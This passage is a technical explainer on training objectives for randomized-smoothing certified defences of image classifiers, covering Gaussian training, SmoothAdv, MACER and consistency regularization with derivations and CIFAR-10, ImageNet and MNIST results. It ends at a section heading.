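# Training objectives for randomized smoothing: MACER, consistency regularization and SmoothMix

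## Why does a smoothed classifier need its own training objective?

Randomized smoothing gives an image classifier a mathematical guarantee against adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a neural network's answer. Researchers have proposed many defences against such images, and stronger attacks have broken most of them. A certified defence instead proves that no alteration within a certain distance of a given image can change the prediction. Randomized smoothing obtains that distance by running a network on many noisy copies of the image and taking a majority vote. When its modern form appeared in 2019, no other certified defence had worked on full-resolution ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

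The guaranteed distance depends on the network, and therefore on its training. The training objectives MACER (2020), consistency regularization (2020) and SmoothMix (2021) aim to increase this distance. MACER and consistency regularization do not search for adversarial examples. SmoothMix does, but it blends them with the original images, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses them unchanged.

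### The certified radius

The technique involves two classifiers. The base classifier f is an ordinary neural network. The smoothed classifier g returns, for an input x, whichever class f returns most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added independently to every pixel value. Write p_A for the probability that f returns this top class on a noisy copy of x, and p_B for the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the prediction of g cannot change within a distance

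R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

of x. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function: Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, and the value grows without limit as its argument approaches 1. The distance is the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values. On an ImageNet picture, an L2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel across its whole range of 255 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

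Most work uses a simpler and looser formula. Since p_B can be at most 1 − p_A, putting 1 − p_A in its place gives

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

At σ = 0.5, a p_A of 0.9 gives a radius of about 0.64, a p_A of 0.99 gives 1.16, and a p_A of 0.999 gives 1.55. The simpler formula never gives a larger radius than the runner-up formula, and *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that it certifies no radius once p_A is one half or below. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.2, the runner-up formula still certifies a radius of about 0.18 at σ = 0.5. Cohen and colleagues accepted the smaller radii because the noisy copies that miss the top class tend to fall in a single other class, which makes 1 − p_A a fairly close bound on p_B.

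The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Suppose we know nothing about f except p_A at x. An attacker who shifts x by δ also shifts its noisy copies by δ. Among the base classifiers with this p_A, the one whose top-class probability falls most has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Its top-class probability drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The result is also tight, meaning that for any shift larger than R, some base classifier with the same class probabilities at x would change its smoothed prediction.

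The radius can therefore be increased only by adding more noise or raising p_A, and more noise lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers classified 77% of test images correctly at σ = 0.25 but only 47% at σ = 1.00. Training objectives are therefore designed to raise p_A at a fixed σ.

### Certification by sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They first run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class. They then run it on 100,000 fresh copies, count how often that class comes up, and convert the count into a lower confidence bound on p_A that fails with probability at most α = 0.001. If the bound exceeds one half, the procedure returns the class and a radius equal to σ times Φ⁻¹ of the bound. Otherwise it abstains. On their graphics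 card, this took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) still put the typical number of network runs at 10,000 to 100,000 per input.

Sampling also limits the certifiable radius. Even if the network assigns all n copies to the same class, the lower bound on p_A is only α^(1/n), which is about 0.99993 for n = 100,000. The largest certifiable radius with this many samples is therefore about 3.8σ, however good the network. Ten times as many samples would raise the limit only to about 4.3σ. At σ = 0.25 the limit with n = 100,000 is 0.95, which is why published tables show zeros at radius 1.00 for that noise level, whatever the training method.

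The guarantee is also limited to L2 perturbations, so it usually doesn't cover an attacker who rotates or shifts the picture, and it holds with high probability rather than certainty. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is constant, not that it is correct, so a wrong answer can have a large radius too. Researchers therefore use labelled test images to measure certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius above r. At r = 0 this is the clean accuracy, with abstentions counted as errors.

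### From ordinary training to Gaussian training

The theorem holds for any base classifier, even one trained without noise, but smoothing such a classifier certifies few images correctly. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports a certified accuracy of 4% at radius 0.5 for a smoothed standard ImageNet network, compared with 52% for a network trained on noisy images. On CIFAR-10, the figures at radius 0.25 were 7% and 59%, and the smoothed network trained without noise had a clean accuracy of 10%, no better than guessing. Lin and colleagues (2026) report the same sharp fall.

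This happens because a Gaussian cloud around an image with thousands of pixel values has almost none of its mass near the image itself, so noisy and natural images hardly overlap. A network trained only on natural images has not learned to classify noisy ones. Its predictions vary across noise samples, so p_A is small and the radius is small or absent. In the *Denoised Smoothing* experiments, putting a denoiser in front of the unchanged network raised the 4% to 33%, still below the 52% reached by retraining.

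Gaussian training, the method of Cohen and colleagues and the baseline for everything later, adds noise of the same σ to each training image and minimizes the usual cross-entropy loss, −log F_y(x + δ). Here F_y is the probability that the network's final softmax layer assigns to the correct class y, and δ is the noise. Their justification runs through a substitute for the vote. Replace each all-or-nothing answer of the base classifier with its softmax output and average over the noise. The result is the soft-smoothed prediction, E[F_y(x + δ)]. Because the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

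log E[F_y(x + δ)] ≥ E[log F_y(x + δ)],

and the right-hand side is the negative of the Gaussian training loss. Lowering that loss thus pushes up a lower bound on the soft-smoothed prediction, which in turn approximates the vote.

Gaussian training does encourage a high p_A, but its loss is poorly matched to the radius. If we idealize the loss as −log p_A, raising p_A from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the loss by 0.59 and, at σ = 0.5, adds 0.64 to the radius. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the loss by only 0.009 but still adds 0.38 to the radius. Once a network classifies nearly all noisy copies correctly, cross-entropy provides very little pressure to correct the rest, even though they determine whether the radius is moderate or large. Cohen and colleagues suspected that there was room for improvement and suggested training for certified accuracy at a chosen radius.

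### SmoothAdv

The first large improvement came from adversarial training, in which each training step finds a damaging perturbation of the input and then updates the network on the perturbed version. Applying this to the base classifier alone yields noticeably weaker certificates. Salman, Yang and colleagues, in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), attacked the smoothed classifier instead. Their method, SmoothAdv, looks for the point x′ within a distance ε of x that maximizes

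−log E[F_y(x′ + δ)],

that is, the point at which the soft-smoothed prediction gives the correct class the least probability. The order of the operations matters. Averaging the losses of the individual noisy copies, E[−log F_y(x′ + δ)], describes a search for an example that fools the base classifier in spite of the noise, and Cohen and colleagues had found attacks of that kind ineffective against smoothed classifiers.

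In practice, SmoothAdv draws m noise samples, uses them to estimate the gradient of the attack objective, moves x′ a step, and repeats this T times with the same noise. It then adds those noise samples to the final x′ and trains on the results. Each attack step needs m forward and backward passes through the network, so the attack adds T × m passes to the m that update the weights. The CIFAR-10 experiments used up to T = 10 and m = 8, which adds 80 passes per image at each training step. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, timed both methods on one machine. An epoch, meaning one run through the CIFAR-10 training set, took 31 seconds with Gaussian training and 1,990 seconds with SmoothAdv. On ImageNet, where Salman and colleagues had used only one noise sample and one or two attack steps, SmoothAdv took about 3.6 times as long as Gaussian training.

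With the best network chosen separately for each radius, the extra training computation raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0.

### Average certified radius and the two kinds of error

Choosing a separate network for each radius conceals a difficulty, because a user has to settle on one. The CIFAR-10 comparison by Zhai and colleagues gives figures for single networks:

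| Training | σ | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.50 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.00 | r = 1.50 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 | 0.416 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.538 |
| Gaussian | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.491 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.709 |

At σ = 0.50 the curves cross. Gaussian training is ahead by 15 points at radius 0 and behind by 15 points at radius 1.00, so we can't tell from the two rows which network is better overall. Zhai and colleagues therefore added a single summary number, the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, and it can be used to rank any two networks. ACR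 became a common metric for these methods, though Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, dispute that it measures robustness.

The metric used to choose a network affects the results in the table. Salman and colleagues had released hundreds of networks and described the loss of clean accuracy as small and occasional. For each σ, Zhai and colleagues chose the one with the highest ACR, and at σ = 0.50 that network had lost 15 points of clean accuracy.

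Where those points went becomes clearer on splitting the error in two, as Zhai and colleagues do in deriving their objective. An input fails to count towards certified accuracy at radius r for one of two reasons: the smoothed classifier gets it wrong, or the smoothed classifier gets it right with too small a radius. In symbols,

1[not certified at r] = 1[g(x) ≠ y] + 1[g(x) = y and R < r],

where 1[·] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Take r = 0.50 in the σ = 0.50 rows. The network with Gaussian training misclassifies 35% of the images and gets another 24% right with too small a radius. The SmoothAdv network misclassifies 50%, but only 6% are right with too small a radius. The total error is nearly the same, 59% against 56%, and its make-up is entirely different. An objective for smoothed classifiers has to deal with both terms, and the usual design is a sum: a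 classification loss plus a robustness term, with a weight λ that sets the balance between them.

### The missing gradient

The obvious robustness term would be the certified radius itself, but gradient descent cannot use it as it stands. A training step can afford only a handful of noisy copies, and the natural estimate of the probability of the correct class is the share of those m copies that the base classifier gets right:

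p̂ = (1/m) Σⱼ 1[f(x + δⱼ) = y].

Every term in the sum is 0 or 1. A slight change to the network's weights moves its scores a little but almost never changes the top-scoring class for any copy, so p̂ doesn't change and its derivative is zero. At the rare settings of the weights where one answer flips, p̂ jumps by 1/m and has no derivative. The problem comes from estimating the probability with a finite count, since the exact probability, taken over all possible noise, varies smoothly with the weights, as Zhai and colleagues note.

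Salman and colleagues met the same obstacle in building their attack, which needs a gradient with respect to the input. They tried estimating that gradient with Stein's lemma, which uses only the network's outputs and works even when those outputs are hard class labels. The resulting attack was weak, probably because the estimate varies too much from one batch of noise to the next.

Training worked with the soft-smoothed prediction, which averages softmax probabilities instead of 0s and 1s. This average changes smoothly with the weights even when it covers only a few noisy copies. A temperature setting controls how sharp the softmax is. As the softmax sharpens, each output approaches 0 or 1, and in the limit the soft average matches the vote. Short of that limit, the two can differ widely. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy, that class wins every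 vote, so its p_A is 1, but its soft-smoothed prediction is 0.6. Further training could raise the 0.6 to 0.9 without changing any votes or increasing the certified radius, so certification after training uses vote counts again. MACER computes a radius from the soft averages and includes it in the loss. Consistency regularization and SmoothMix, which also uses adversarial examples, are designed to enlarge the radius without computing it during training.

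## How does MACER put the certified radius into the loss?

MACER, short for "maximizing the certified radius", adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the radius around a correctly classified input falls short of a target. To arrive at the form of the penalty, Zhai and colleagues required each term of the loss to be an upper bound on the error it replaces, to be differentiable in the network's weights, and to have a numerically stable value and gradient.

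### An upper bound on the error

MACER replaces the classification error with cross-entropy. For the robustness error, a correct prediction whose radius R is below r, it uses a hinge loss, meaning a penalty that falls in a straight line and then stays at zero:

λ · max{r + s − R, 0} · 1[g(x) = y].

Here s is a positive safety margin, and λ must be at least 1/s. If the input is correctly classified but R is below r, the expression in braces exceeds s, so the penalty exceeds λs, which is at least 1. In every other case the robustness error is 0 and the penalty cannot be negative, so the penalty is still an upper bound. The cross-entropy bound needs a constant factor that the paper leaves out. An input whose true class has an average probability of 0.49 can be misclassified, yet its cross-entropy is only 0.71, which is less than the classification error of 1.

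The factor 1[g(x) = y] restricts the penalty to inputs that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly. Misclassified inputs contribute only cross-entropy, which is relevant to the later criticism that such objectives neglect hard inputs.

### A differentiable radius

A vote count over a few noisy copies has no useful gradient, so MACER computes the radius from the soft-smoothed prediction. For m noisy copies of an input, let

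ẑ_c = (1/m) Σⱼ F_c(x + δⱼ)

be the average softmax probability of class c. The soft radius is then

R_soft = σξ/2, with ξ = Φ⁻¹(ẑ_y) − Φ⁻¹(ẑ_b),

where y is the true class and b is the runner-up, the other class with the highest average. This is the runner-up formula for the certified radius with average probabilities in place of vote shares.

If the averages are exact, the soft radius is a valid certificate, though for a slightly different classifier, one that returns the class with the highest average probability instead of the most votes. The proof uses a lemma from Salman and colleagues, which states that for any function h with values between 0 and 1, moving x by a distance d changes Φ⁻¹(E[h(x + δ)]) by at most d/σ. (This transformed average is therefore Lipschitz in x with constant 1/σ.) A shift of length d lowers the transformed average of the true class by at most d/σ and raises that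 of any rival by at most d/σ. The gap between them starts at ξ or more and shrinks by at most 2d/σ, so the true class stays ahead as long as d is less than σξ/2, which is the soft radius. Salman and colleagues had used the same argument on 0/1 votes to give a shorter proof of the ordinary certified radius.

In practice the averages are estimates, so a soft certificate also needs a confidence bound. Zhai and colleagues derive two. The simpler one subtracts √(−ln α / 2n) from the measured average, which is about 0.006 for n = 100,000 copies and α = 0.001. Even a network that gave the true class a probability of 1 on every copy could certify a radius of only about 2.5σ, compared with 3.8σ for vote counting. The second bound uses the variance of the outputs and is tighter, but vote counting still certified consistently larger radii on nine CIFAR-10 networks, so MACER trains with soft averages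 but certifies by counting votes.

How closely the two radii agree depends on the inverse temperature β. The network produces a raw score u_c for each class, and the softmax converts the scores to probabilities:

F_c = exp(βu_c) / Σ exp(βu_c′).

The usual setting is β = 1. In the earlier example, the network gives the correct class 0.6 on every noisy copy. If a single rival has the other 0.4, raising β to 16 lifts the soft average from 0.6 to 0.998 without changing the votes. Raising β much further nearly eliminates the gradient again, because a saturated softmax barely responds to small changes in the scores.

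Zhai and colleagues chose β = 16. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, this gave an ACR of 0.556, compared with 0.513 for β = 1 and 0.517 for β = 64. Salman and colleagues had found that a large β could make training unstable. MACER avoids this problem by using the large β only in the radius penalty, not in the cross-entropy.

### Why the penalty needs a cap

Maximizing the soft radius without the hinge would be simpler, but inputs that already had large radii would produce very large gradients and could outweigh the rest of the batch. This is because the slope of Φ⁻¹ grows without limit as the average approaches 1. It is about 3.6 at 0.8, 38 at 0.99 and 300 at 0.999.

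The hinge removes an input from the penalty once its radius reaches the target r + s. Writing γ for 2(r + s)/σ turns the penalty into

(λσ/2) · max{γ − ξ, 0},

so γ is a cap on ξ. Zhai and colleagues prove that the gradient with respect to the averages is bounded below this cap. For γ = 8, the value in all their main experiments, the bound for the true class is easy to work out. The runner-up's average is at most 1 − ẑ_y, so ξ is at least 2Φ⁻¹(ẑ_y). Any input still under penalty therefore has Φ⁻¹(ẑ_y) below 4, which puts ẑ_y below 0.99997 and the slope below about 7,500. That is steep but finite.

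A cap of γ = 8 corresponds to a target radius of 4σ, slightly above the 3.8σ maximum that certification with 100,000 samples can return. The cap therefore prevents numerical problems while exempting few inputs from the penalty. Lower caps restrict the radius. At σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at radius 0.75 was 26% with γ = 2 and 43% with γ = 8. Raising γ to 16 brought no further gain, and ACR fell from 0.556 to 0.534.

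### The algorithm, with a worked example

One training step of MACER runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of n labelled inputs and make m noisy copies of each (the paper writes k for m).
2. Run the base classifier on all the copies and average its softmax outputs for each input.
3. Collect the inputs whose true class has the highest average in a set G.
4. For each input in G, find the runner-up class and compute ξ.
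5. Take one gradient step on the weights to reduce

−(1/n) Σ ln ẑ_y + (λσ/2n) Σ_G max{γ − ξ, 0}.

The first sum runs over the whole batch and the second only over G. When m is above 1, the first sum differs slightly from the Gaussian training loss because it takes the logarithm of the average probability, whereas Gaussian training averages the logarithms. With m = 1 and λ = 0, MACER reduces to Gaussian training.

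This example uses σ = 0.25, λ = 12 and γ = 8. For simplicity, both terms use the same averages, 0.80 for the true class and 0.15 for the runner-up. The cross-entropy is −ln 0.80, or about 0.22. Since Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.15) is −1.04, ξ is 1.88 and the soft radius is 0.125 × 1.88, or about 0.23. The penalty is 12 × 0.125 × (8 − 1.88), or about 9.2.

The penalty is about 40 times as large as the cross-entropy, but at ẑ_y = 0.80 its gradient is only about four times as large. There, the penalty falls at a rate of 5.4 per unit of probability and the cross-entropy at 1.25. At ẑ_y = 0.99 the rates are 56 and 1.0, so MACER keeps training the model to correct the last few misclassified noisy copies.

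Because the penalty applies only to inputs in G, it jumps from zero to almost 12 when an input becomes correctly classified, so the total loss can rise as the classifier improves. The jump contributes nothing to the gradient.

The size of the penalty can also cause problems when it is combined with a different kind of loss. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) uses the MACER hinge to train agents by reinforcement learning. Because only the reinforcement-learning loss is clipped, the paper applies the hinge in a separate small update after each reinforcement-learning update.

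### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For CIFAR-10, Zhai and colleagues used 16 noisy copies per image, with λ = 12 at σ = 0.25 and λ = 4 at σ = 0.50. At σ = 1.00 they began with λ = 0 and switched to 12 after lowering the learning rate. For ImageNet they used two copies, with λ = 6 at σ = 0.25 and λ = 3 at the higher noise levels. The table compares the resulting networks with the SmoothAdv networks that had the highest ACR. "Large radius" means a radius near the upper end of the certifiable range at each noise level.

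| Dataset | σ | Training | Clean accuracy | Large radius | Certified accuracy there | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.538 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | MACER | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.556 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | SmoothAdv | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.29 | 0.709 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | MACER | 0.66 | 1.50 | 0.19 | 0.726 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | SmoothAdv | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.17 | 0.787 |
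| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | MACER | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.16 | 0.792 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.528 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | MACER | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.544 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | SmoothAdv | 0.54 | 1.50 | 0.37 | 0.815 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | MACER | 0.64 | 1.50 | 0.31 | 0.831 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | SmoothAdv | 0.40 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 1.003 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | MACER | 0.48 | 3.00 | 0.14 | 1.008 |

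MACER has a higher ACR than SmoothAdv in all six comparisons, but the margins are small. In most rows, MACER's higher accuracy at small radii outweighs its lower accuracy at large ones. At σ = 0.50 on CIFAR-10, MACER is 16 points ahead in clean accuracy but 10 points behind at radius 1.50, so SmoothAdv is the better choice for someone who needs robustness at that radius, despite its lower ACR.

The difference in training time is clearer. MACER runs no attack, so each noisy copy needs only one forward and one backward pass. A CIFAR-10 epoch took 504 seconds, 16 times as long as Gaussian training, which uses a single copy, and about a quarter as long as SmoothAdv. Zhai and colleagues used part of the time saved to train for longer, 440 epochs instead of 150. At σ = 0.25, total training time was 61.6 hours for MACER and 82.9 for SmoothAdv. On ImageNet, it was 117.9 and 193.1 hours. A 150-epoch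 MACER run on CIFAR-10 took 21.0 hours and reached an ACR of 0.531, slightly below SmoothAdv's 0.538. At σ = 0.50, the shorter run reached 0.712, compared with 0.709 for SmoothAdv.

Varying λ on CIFAR-10, with 16 copies throughout, shows the trade between accuracy and radius:

| λ | Clean accuracy (σ = 0.25) | r = 0.75 (σ = 0.25) | ACR (σ = 0.25) | Clean accuracy (σ = 0.50) | r = 1.50 (σ = 0.50) | ACR (σ = 0.50) |
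|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.488 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.515 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.516 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.662 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.540 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.726 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.550 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.711 |

The number of copies matters more at the higher noise level. With λ = 12 and σ = 0.25, ACR rises from 0.448 with one copy to 0.519 with two and 0.556 with sixteen. At σ = 0.50, the same copy counts give 0.306, 0.589 and 0.712. The single-copy network at σ = 0.50 has a lower ACR than one with plain Gaussian training (0.491), and its clean accuracy is only 36%. One softmax output is a very poor estimate of an average over noise, and β = 16 makes the estimate worse by pushing each output towards 0 or 1.

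### How much of the gain holds up

The λ = 0 row shows the results without the radius term. At σ = 0.25 its ACR is 0.488, compared with 0.416 for the Gaussian baseline and 0.556 for the full method, so about half of the improvement does not come from the radius term. The gain in clean accuracy does not come from it either, since the λ = 0 network scores 82% and the full method 81%. The likely causes are the sixteen copies per image and the longer training, as the 150-epoch MACER run had a clean accuracy of only 76%. At σ = 0.50 the radius term accounts for about nine tenths of the improvement in ACR: the baseline has 0.491, the λ = 0 network 0.515 and the full method 0.726.

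A more serious problem concerns the test images. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, re-evaluated the released MACER networks and got lower figures than the original paper. They traced the discrepancy to the official code, which by default certifies 500 contiguous images from the test set. With so few images, the standard error of an accuracy near 60% is about two points. Jeong and Shin used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images:

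| σ | MACER, original figure | MACER, full test set | Best SmoothAdv, full test set | Gaussian, full test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.556 | 0.531 | 0.544 | 0.424 |
| 0.50 | 0.726 | 0.691 | 0.717 | 0.525 |
| 1.00 | 0.792 | 0.744 | 0.785 | 0.542 |

MACER's ACR is lower than in the MACER paper at every noise level, while SmoothAdv's is nearly unchanged. SmoothAdv now has the higher ACR at all three noise levels, so the claim that MACER beats adversarial training on ACR for CIFAR-10 no longer holds. MACER's ACR is still much higher than that of Gaussian training.

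Results on the full test set also weaken the case that MACER preserves clean accuracy better than SmoothAdv does. At σ = 0.50, MACER's clean accuracy is 64.2%, against 53.1% for the SmoothAdv network with the best ACR. But Jeong and Shin also tested a SmoothAdv network trained with a smaller attack radius, and it nearly matches MACER. Its clean accuracy is 64.4%, its ACR is 0.689 against MACER's 0.691, and its certified accuracy is within two points of MACER's at every radius. Much of the apparent difference between the methods at this noise level therefore comes from SmoothAdv's settings.

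MACER can also give a lower ACR than Gaussian training. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Jeong and Shin trained five models with each method at σ = 1.00. The mean ACR was 1.595 for MACER and 1.618 for Gaussian training. They had to cut λ from 16 to 6 to get MACER to train successfully.

MACER's speed advantage also depends on the SmoothAdv settings. Jeong and Shin measured 14.1 hours for MACER and 23.1 for SmoothAdv on CIFAR-10, though MACER used about three times as much graphics memory (9.4 GB against 3.0 GB). In *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing*, Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2023) used SmoothAdv with two attack steps instead of ten and found that MACER was slower, taking 32.8 hours for 440 epochs against 8 to 15.5 hours for SmoothAdv. They also retrained MACER on ImageNet with the published settings and obtained ACRs of 0.438, 0.628 and 0.634 at the three noise levels,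 far below the original 0.544, 0.831 and 1.008. This is weak evidence because a rival group reran the baseline and used only 500 test images, but the choice of images is unlikely to explain gaps that large.

Liu and colleagues' own method, AdvMacer, combines MACER with SmoothAdv. It uses the SmoothAdv attack to find an adversarial example, then computes both terms of the MACER loss there instead of at the original image. On the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images, AdvMacer reached ACRs of 0.554, 0.742 and 0.794 from the lowest noise level to the highest, compared with 0.541, 0.735 and 0.758 for SmoothAdv with the same training compute. The radius term therefore seems to improve adversarial training, although the gains at the two lower noise levels are small for a sample of 500 images.

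## How do consistency regularization and SmoothMix enlarge the radius indirectly?

Unlike MACER, consistency regularization and SmoothMix leave the radius out of the loss. Consistency regularization trains the base classifier to give the same prediction on every noisy copy of an image. SmoothMix trains it to be less confident at points between an image and an adversarial example.

### Identical predictions are enough

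Jeong and Shin begin with the same two errors as MACER. They leave the classification error to Gaussian training and look for a condition that removes the robustness error, a correct prediction with too small a radius. For a target radius r,

1[g(x) = y and R < r] ≤ 1[R < r] = 1[p_A < Φ(r/σ)].

The inequality follows from dropping the requirement that the prediction be correct, and the equality follows from rearranging R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If the network's softmax output is the same for all noise, it predicts the same class for every noise sample, so p_A is 1 and the right-hand side is zero for any r.

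The radius depends only on the votes, so the outputs don't need to be identical. The dropped requirement is a more serious problem, because without it the bound no longer depends on the label, and a network that gave every image the same class would satisfy the bound perfectly.

### Disagreement and entropy

Let F̂(x) be the soft-smoothed prediction, averaged over m noisy copies. In an October 2020 preprint, Jeong and Shin penalize the cross-entropy between each noisy prediction and this average:

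L_con = −(1/m) Σⱼ Σ_c F̂_c(x) ln F_c(x + δⱼ).

They add λL_con to the Gaussian training loss. The penalty splits exactly into two parts:

L_con = (1/m) Σⱼ KL(F̂(x) ‖ F(x + δⱼ)) + H(F̂(x)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here the noisy predictions from their average. H is the entropy of the average, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely.

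If there are two classes and m = 2, with predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the average prediction is (0.7, 0.3). The cross-entropy is 0.76 for the first prediction and 0.69 for the second, so L_con is 0.73. Disagreement contributes 0.12 of this and entropy contributes 0.61. If both predictions were (0.7, 0.3), the disagreement term would be zero and L_con would still be 0.61. If both were (0.99, 0.01), L_con would be only 0.06.

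The entropy part prevents the model from achieving consistency by predicting (0.5, 0.5) everywhere. With a large λ, penalties on disagreement alone often pushed predictions close to uniform. On MNIST at σ = 1.00 and λ = 20, the disagreement part alone gave an ACR of 1.713, compared with 1.750 for the full penalty and 1.620 for Gaussian training.

A heavily weighted entropy part can also reinforce mistakes. Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 0.4 on every noisy copy and a single rival class the other 0.6. At λ = 10, the total loss is 7.6. Lowering the true class's probability to 0.03 reduces the total to 4.9, because the weighted entropy falls by more than the classification loss rises. In the version published at NeurIPS, Jeong and Shin weight the parts separately, with λ on disagreement and usually a fixed 0.5 on entropy. With that loss, the same change raises the total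 from 1.3 to 3.6, because the rise in classification loss is now larger than the fall in weighted entropy.

Neither version needs many noisy copies, but each needs at least two because it compares predictions across copies. In the preprint, going from two copies to eight raised the MNIST ACR at σ = 1.00 only from 1.750 to 1.771. MACER's radius term, by contrast, worked poorly with two copies at σ = 0.50.

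Jeong and Shin also argue that consistency avoids a flaw in methods built on soft averages, which push the softmax output towards 1 even though the vote does not require it. For one MNIST test image, they plotted the gap in log-probability between the true class and the most likely other class over 10,000 noise draws. Their network's gaps were smaller and varied less than the SmoothAdv network's, while MACER's reached the hundreds. A single image is limited evidence. The entropy term also rewards confidence, so consistency differs from the soft methods in degree.

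### Why stability training does worse

Stability training, a method from 2019, has a similar formula. It applies the classification loss to the clean image and adds a penalty for any difference between the clean and noisy predictions:

CE(F(x), y) + λ · CE(F(x), F(x + δ)),

where CE is cross-entropy. The clean prediction serves as the reference, so the network has to classify clean and noisy images equally well. Consistency regularization compares noisy predictions only with each other, and the clean image never enters the loss. Since the smoothed classifier votes only on noisy copies, performance on the clean image is an unnecessary demand.

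On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50, the best stability-trained network had an ACR of 0.521, slightly below the 0.525 from Gaussian training. Stability training also worked only with small weights. The *Supplementary Material* to the published consistency paper reports accuracy of 10% to 11%, which is chance level, at every noise level when the weight λ was 5 or more.

### What consistency gains and costs

In the preprint's CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.50, λ = 10 raised ACR from 0.525 to 0.725 and lowered clean accuracy only from 65.7% to 64.8%. Doubling λ to 20 raised ACR by only another 0.012, to 0.737, and lowered clean accuracy by almost six more points, to 59.0%. Both ACRs are higher than SmoothAdv's best of 0.717.

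Training with consistency regularization took 8.7 hours, about twice the 4.6 hours of Gaussian training, because each image needs two noisy copies. MACER took 14.1 hours and SmoothAdv took 23.1. Memory use was the same as for Gaussian training.

The penalty can also be added to SmoothAdv. In the published version, this raised the best ACR at σ = 1.00 from 0.785 to 0.816, while clean accuracy fell from 45.6% to 41.7%. The benefit was less dependable at σ = 0.50, where the preprint's loss left ACR unchanged at 0.716 and the published loss raised it to 0.726.

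SmoothAdv had slightly higher ACRs than consistency regularization on ImageNet. In the preprint, consistency regularization with λ = 10 reached 0.809 at σ = 0.50 and 1.008 at σ = 1.00, compared with 0.825 and 1.040 for SmoothAdv and 0.733 and 0.875 for Gaussian training. The published version used λ = 5 and reports 0.822 and 0.982 for consistency regularization. In that version, SmoothAdv also had higher ACRs on two smaller CIFAR-10 networks, by 0.006 and 0.010.

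When λ is too large, the missing label in the bound becomes a practical problem. The preprint varied λ on MNIST at σ = 1.00:

| λ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at r = 2.50 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.4% | 10.8% | 1.620 |
| 10 | 94.2% | 22.7% | 1.743 |
| 20 | 92.5% | 26.8% | 1.750 |
| 30 | 87.4% | 29.9% | 1.713 |
| 35 | 81.6% | 31.4% | 1.654 |
| 40 | 11.3% | 11.3% | 0.432 |

At λ = 40, accuracy is 11.3% at every radius in the table. The ACR matches 11.3% of 3.8, the largest certifiable radius, so practically every correctly classified image has the maximum radius. A network that answered "1" for every digit would produce these figures, and it would be perfectly consistent but useless as a classifier. The published loss does not prevent this failure. With that loss, clean accuracy fell from 93.0% at λ = 20 to 73.2% at λ = 25 and 15.2% at λ = 50, according to the *Supplementary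 Material*.

### Over-confidence near the input

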